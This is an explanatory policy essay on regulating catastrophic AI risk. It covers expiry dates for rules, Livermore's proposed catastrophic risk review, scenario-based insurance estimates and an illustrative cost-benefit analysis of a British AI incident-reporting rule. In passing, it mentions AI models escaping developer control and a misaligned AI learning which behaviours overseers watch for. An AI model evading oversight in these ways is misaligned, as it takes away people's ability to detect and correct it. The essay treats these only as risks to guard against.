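A rule made quickly should have an expiry date, so that somebody has to check whether it works. A duty to review the rule is not enough, as Britain's forty overdue reviews show. If the rule will lapse without a review, its supporters have a strong reason to get one done.

Reviews can achieve something when a government takes them seriously. In 2011 Barack Obama ordered American agencies to look for existing rules to change or repeal, and gave them 120 days to produce a plan. They eventually identified several hundred changes, with promised net savings of billions of dollars. Livermore calls this a useful innovation but admits that the agencies might have done more good by spending the time on something else.

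Expiry dates can also remove good rules, because a legislature may be too busy or too divided to renew them. Companies might do the minimum and wait for a rule to lapse. And if a rule is meant to prevent a rare disaster, a few years without a disaster are almost no evidence that the rule works. Legislators therefore have to specify from the start what the review will measure, such as how many warnings officials received and what they did about them.

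### Livermore's catastrophic risk review

Everything so far assumes that somebody has proposed a rule, but Livermore designed his catastrophic risk review for dangers that no agency has taken up. When agencies choose what to work on, they respond to courts, Congress, the White House, lobbyists and the latest scandal, and they have no formal step for identifying which neglected problem is most worth solving.

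This would matter less if agencies regulated everything they could, as some economists have argued, because OIRA would then only need to stop bad rules. In one version of this theory, agency heads want bigger budgets and wider powers. Livermore replies that their pay doesn't rise with their budgets, and that many of them would rather avoid the controversy that expansion brings. The law also burdens action more than inaction. An agency has to gather evidence, consult the public and defend its rule in court, all of which it can usually avoid by doing nothing.

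Livermore gives three reasons why agencies are especially likely to neglect catastrophes. There may be no agency that is clearly responsible. Most of the victims would be foreigners or people not yet born, who can't vote. And people find small probabilities hard to think about. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of an asteroid strike sounds negligible, but over 50,000 years it adds up to about 5%. He concedes that films and fear can lead people to exaggerate some dangers.

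He has drafted a presidential order for the review. OIRA would convene a working group, and each agency would send the group a plan for finding catastrophic risks within its own area, including those from AI, pandemics and weapons of mass destruction. After public comment, and within 300 days of the order, the group would recommend new rules or laws. It could also suggest research or better methods of analysis. Once the group had worked through the backlog, the review would become a regular process.

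The closest precedent is the dozen or so prompt letters that OIRA sent under George W. Bush. In one, which Livermore considers perhaps the most successful, OIRA asked the Food and Drug Administration to move ahead with labelling trans fats in food. Others concerned workplace defibrillators and off-centre car crashes. The letters show that OIRA can encourage regulation as well as restrain it. But trans fats were a familiar hazard that an agency already oversaw, which isn't true of frontier AI.

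The draft order has some of the weaknesses that let other studies end without action. Nothing happens if the group misses its deadline, nobody has to respond to the recommendations, and agencies need only take part as far as their "resources and regulatory priorities" allow. An agency that neglects a risk because it isn't a priority could use the same reason to avoid taking part. Requiring every agency to publicly accept or reject each recommendation within a few months would help.

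Livermore's 2022 argument fits AI less well now that legislators in several countries have noticed the risk and drafted or passed frontier AI laws. His point about responsibility still holds in the US, where no agency has a clear duty to deal with the risk. A standing review could be most useful for dangers that no bill yet addresses.

### Turning stories into estimates

Any such review would need a way to estimate the damage from events that have never happened. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose combining detailed stories with insurance methods. This is meant to help analysts list disasters they would otherwise miss, because people tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

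They take their model from an American terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one, a car bomb in central Atlanta contains 100 pounds of TNT and a large amount of radioactive caesium. The wind carries the caesium about ten kilometres north-east. Insurers know which buildings and workers they cover in that area, so they can estimate the claims for damage, lost business and medical care.

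Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI, in repeated rounds:

1. One team writes a specific story. In their example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then use.
2. A separate group of insurance experts estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do.
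3. An agency combines these figures with data on real events, publishes the result and asks for another story.

The expected yearly loss is the frequency of each event multiplied by its average damage, added up over all the events. Suppose the experts consider three stories and give these (invented) figures:

| Story | Yearly chance | Damage | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agent on a subway | 0.2% | £20bn | £40m |
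| Attack on a power grid | 0.5% | £10bn | £50m |
| Failure of payment systems | 1% | £3bn | £30m |

The total is £120 million a year. An analyst who counted only past events would estimate zero, and one who had a one-in-four chance of thinking of each story would estimate £30 million on average.

The two groups work separately so that the experts can be sceptical. A writer may become attached to a frightening plot, and an underwriter who had no part in it can say it will almost certainly never happen. This could correct exaggerated fears as well as complacency. The stories may also show where someone could have stopped the attack, for example by checking who was buying the ingredients. That could be useful even if the estimates are poor.

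The estimates deserve much less trust than their precision suggests. The Atlanta exercise asked insurers mainly for their losses, so it doesn't show that they can judge how likely an unprecedented attack is. The level of detail is also a problem. A nerve-agent attack on five particular subway lines on a particular morning has almost no chance of happening, so the experts have to estimate the chance of all similar attacks and make sure that no two scenarios cover the same attacks.

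Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that analysts who don't use stories underestimate the risk. But they measure the shortfall against the estimate the stories produce, since nobody knows the true risk. They also assume that experts' errors in estimating damage average out to zero. If experts consistently exaggerated the damage, analysts who don't use stories could be closer to the truth.

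They acknowledge other limits. The basic model treats events as independent, but attacks may cluster once somebody finds a new method, and damage to a power grid can spread to banks and hospitals. Writers may favour dramatic plots or subjects they know. Published stories could give terrorists ideas, or show a misaligned AI system which behaviour its overseers were watching for. The estimate also leaves out events nobody has imagined, so a long list of stories can make officials overconfident.

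The method also has no natural end. In the model, an agency should continue as long as the next story is worth more than the resources it takes to produce, and there may always be new kinds of AI worth writing about. A government that waited for the process to finish before regulating might never regulate. It would do better to build a collection of stories and estimates in advance, so that officials can use them when a rule comes up. Carpenter and colleagues say the best test of their idea is to try it.

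### An example: reporting serious incidents

Suppose Britain is considering a rule requiring developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents to the government. These would include deaths, theft of a model, and a model acting dangerously outside its developer's control. As in California, companies would have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives were in danger. The costs and probabilities below are invented, but an assessment could follow the same steps.

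California and the EU already require such reports from many of the same companies, so the assessment counts only additional reports and warnings as effects of a British rule. Officials compare doing nothing with a voluntary scheme, a mandatory scheme, and a mandatory scheme with yearly outside audits.

The rule covers ten companies. Each spends £300,000 on setting up its procedures, or £1 million a year across all ten when spread over three years. Each also spends £200,000 a year on staff and reports, and the government spends £3 million a year on an office to read the reports. In total, the mandatory scheme costs £6 million a year. The voluntary scheme costs £4 million, and adding audits to the mandatory one costs another £20 million.

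If the yearly risk of a £30 billion disaster is 1%, the mandatory scheme has to remove 2% of that risk to break even. If the risk is 0.1%, it has to remove 20%. For a £1 trillion disaster at the same two risk levels, the figures are 0.06% and 0.6%.

To judge whether reporting could remove that much, officials can break the question into steps. Suppose a third of disasters would follow a smaller incident of the same kind. The company notices half of those incidents and reports 80% of the ones it notices. The office recognises the danger in half of the reports, and somebody acts in time in half of those cases:

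1/3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3.3%

Under the voluntary scheme, companies report only 40% of what they notice, which halves the result. With audits, they notice 60% of incidents instead of half. If the yearly risk is 1%, the options compare like this:

| Option | Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Net benefit, £30bn disaster | Net benefit, £1tn disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports | £4m | 1.7% | £1m | £163m |
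| Mandatory reports | £6m | 3.3% | £4m | £327m |
| Mandatory reports and audits | £26m | 4% | −£14m | £374m |

Mandatory reporting does better than the voluntary scheme in both cases, but audits are worth adding only if the disaster could be very large. The government can therefore adopt reporting now and leave audits for later. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, mandatory reporting loses £5 million a year in the smaller case and gains £27 million in the larger one.

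The Californian and EU rules slightly weaken the case for a British one. If California and the EU would have passed on half of the useful warnings anyway, a British rule removes only 1.7% of the risk, which is below the 2% needed to justify its costs. But companies could reuse reports they had already written for the foreign rules. If that halves their costs, the British rule needs to remove only 1.5%.

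The rule could also pay for itself without any catastrophe. Preventing one £60 million failure every ten years would be enough.

After three years without a report of a model escaping its developer's control, officials could be 95% confident that companies report fewer than about one such incident a year on average. They couldn't conclude that none had happened, because companies may miss or hide incidents. The reports could also help the government decide on more expensive rules. The £100 million testing rule loses £70 million a year if the yearly risk of a £30 billion disaster is 1%. If incident reports make the government 10 percentage points less likely to adopt that rule by mistake, they are worth £7 million a year, which is more than the reporting scheme costs.

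If the risk of a disaster is 1% and it would cost £1 trillion, each month without mandatory reporting costs £27 million. If the risk is 0.1% and the disaster would cost £30 billion, each month without it saves about £0.4 million. Delaying mandatory reporting for a year-long study could therefore save about £5 million or cost more than £300 million, so the study would have to be very informative to justify the delay.

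An assessment could come with a deadline and a default. Officials would get 90 days to consult companies and finish the assessment, and ministers would get another 30 to publish a decision with reasons. If ministers missed that date, a narrower rule covering only deaths, model theft and loss of control would take effect for one year. Companies would prefer no rule and campaigners a broader one, so both would have some reason to want a decision on time. Parliament would have to put the default in the Act, because a department can't bind itself in this way.

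**Side effects.** If the government punishes companies for what they report, they may stop looking for problems. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, surveyed 24 American experts in early 2025. The experts considered voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the two most promising approaches, and mandatory audits among the least. They were pessimistic about most of the options, and a panel of 24 can't settle the question, but their answers suggest treating companies leniently if they report promptly and saving heavy fines for those that conceal an incident. The office would also need good security, because the reports would describe weaknesses that criminals could use.

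After three years, an outside reviewer counts the reports, checks how quickly they arrived, and looks for warnings that led a company or the government to change something. The rule expires after four years unless Parliament renews it, with one six-month extension if the review is late. If the office has received many reports but nobody has changed anything because of them, Parliament should either give the office the power to act on them or let the rule expire.
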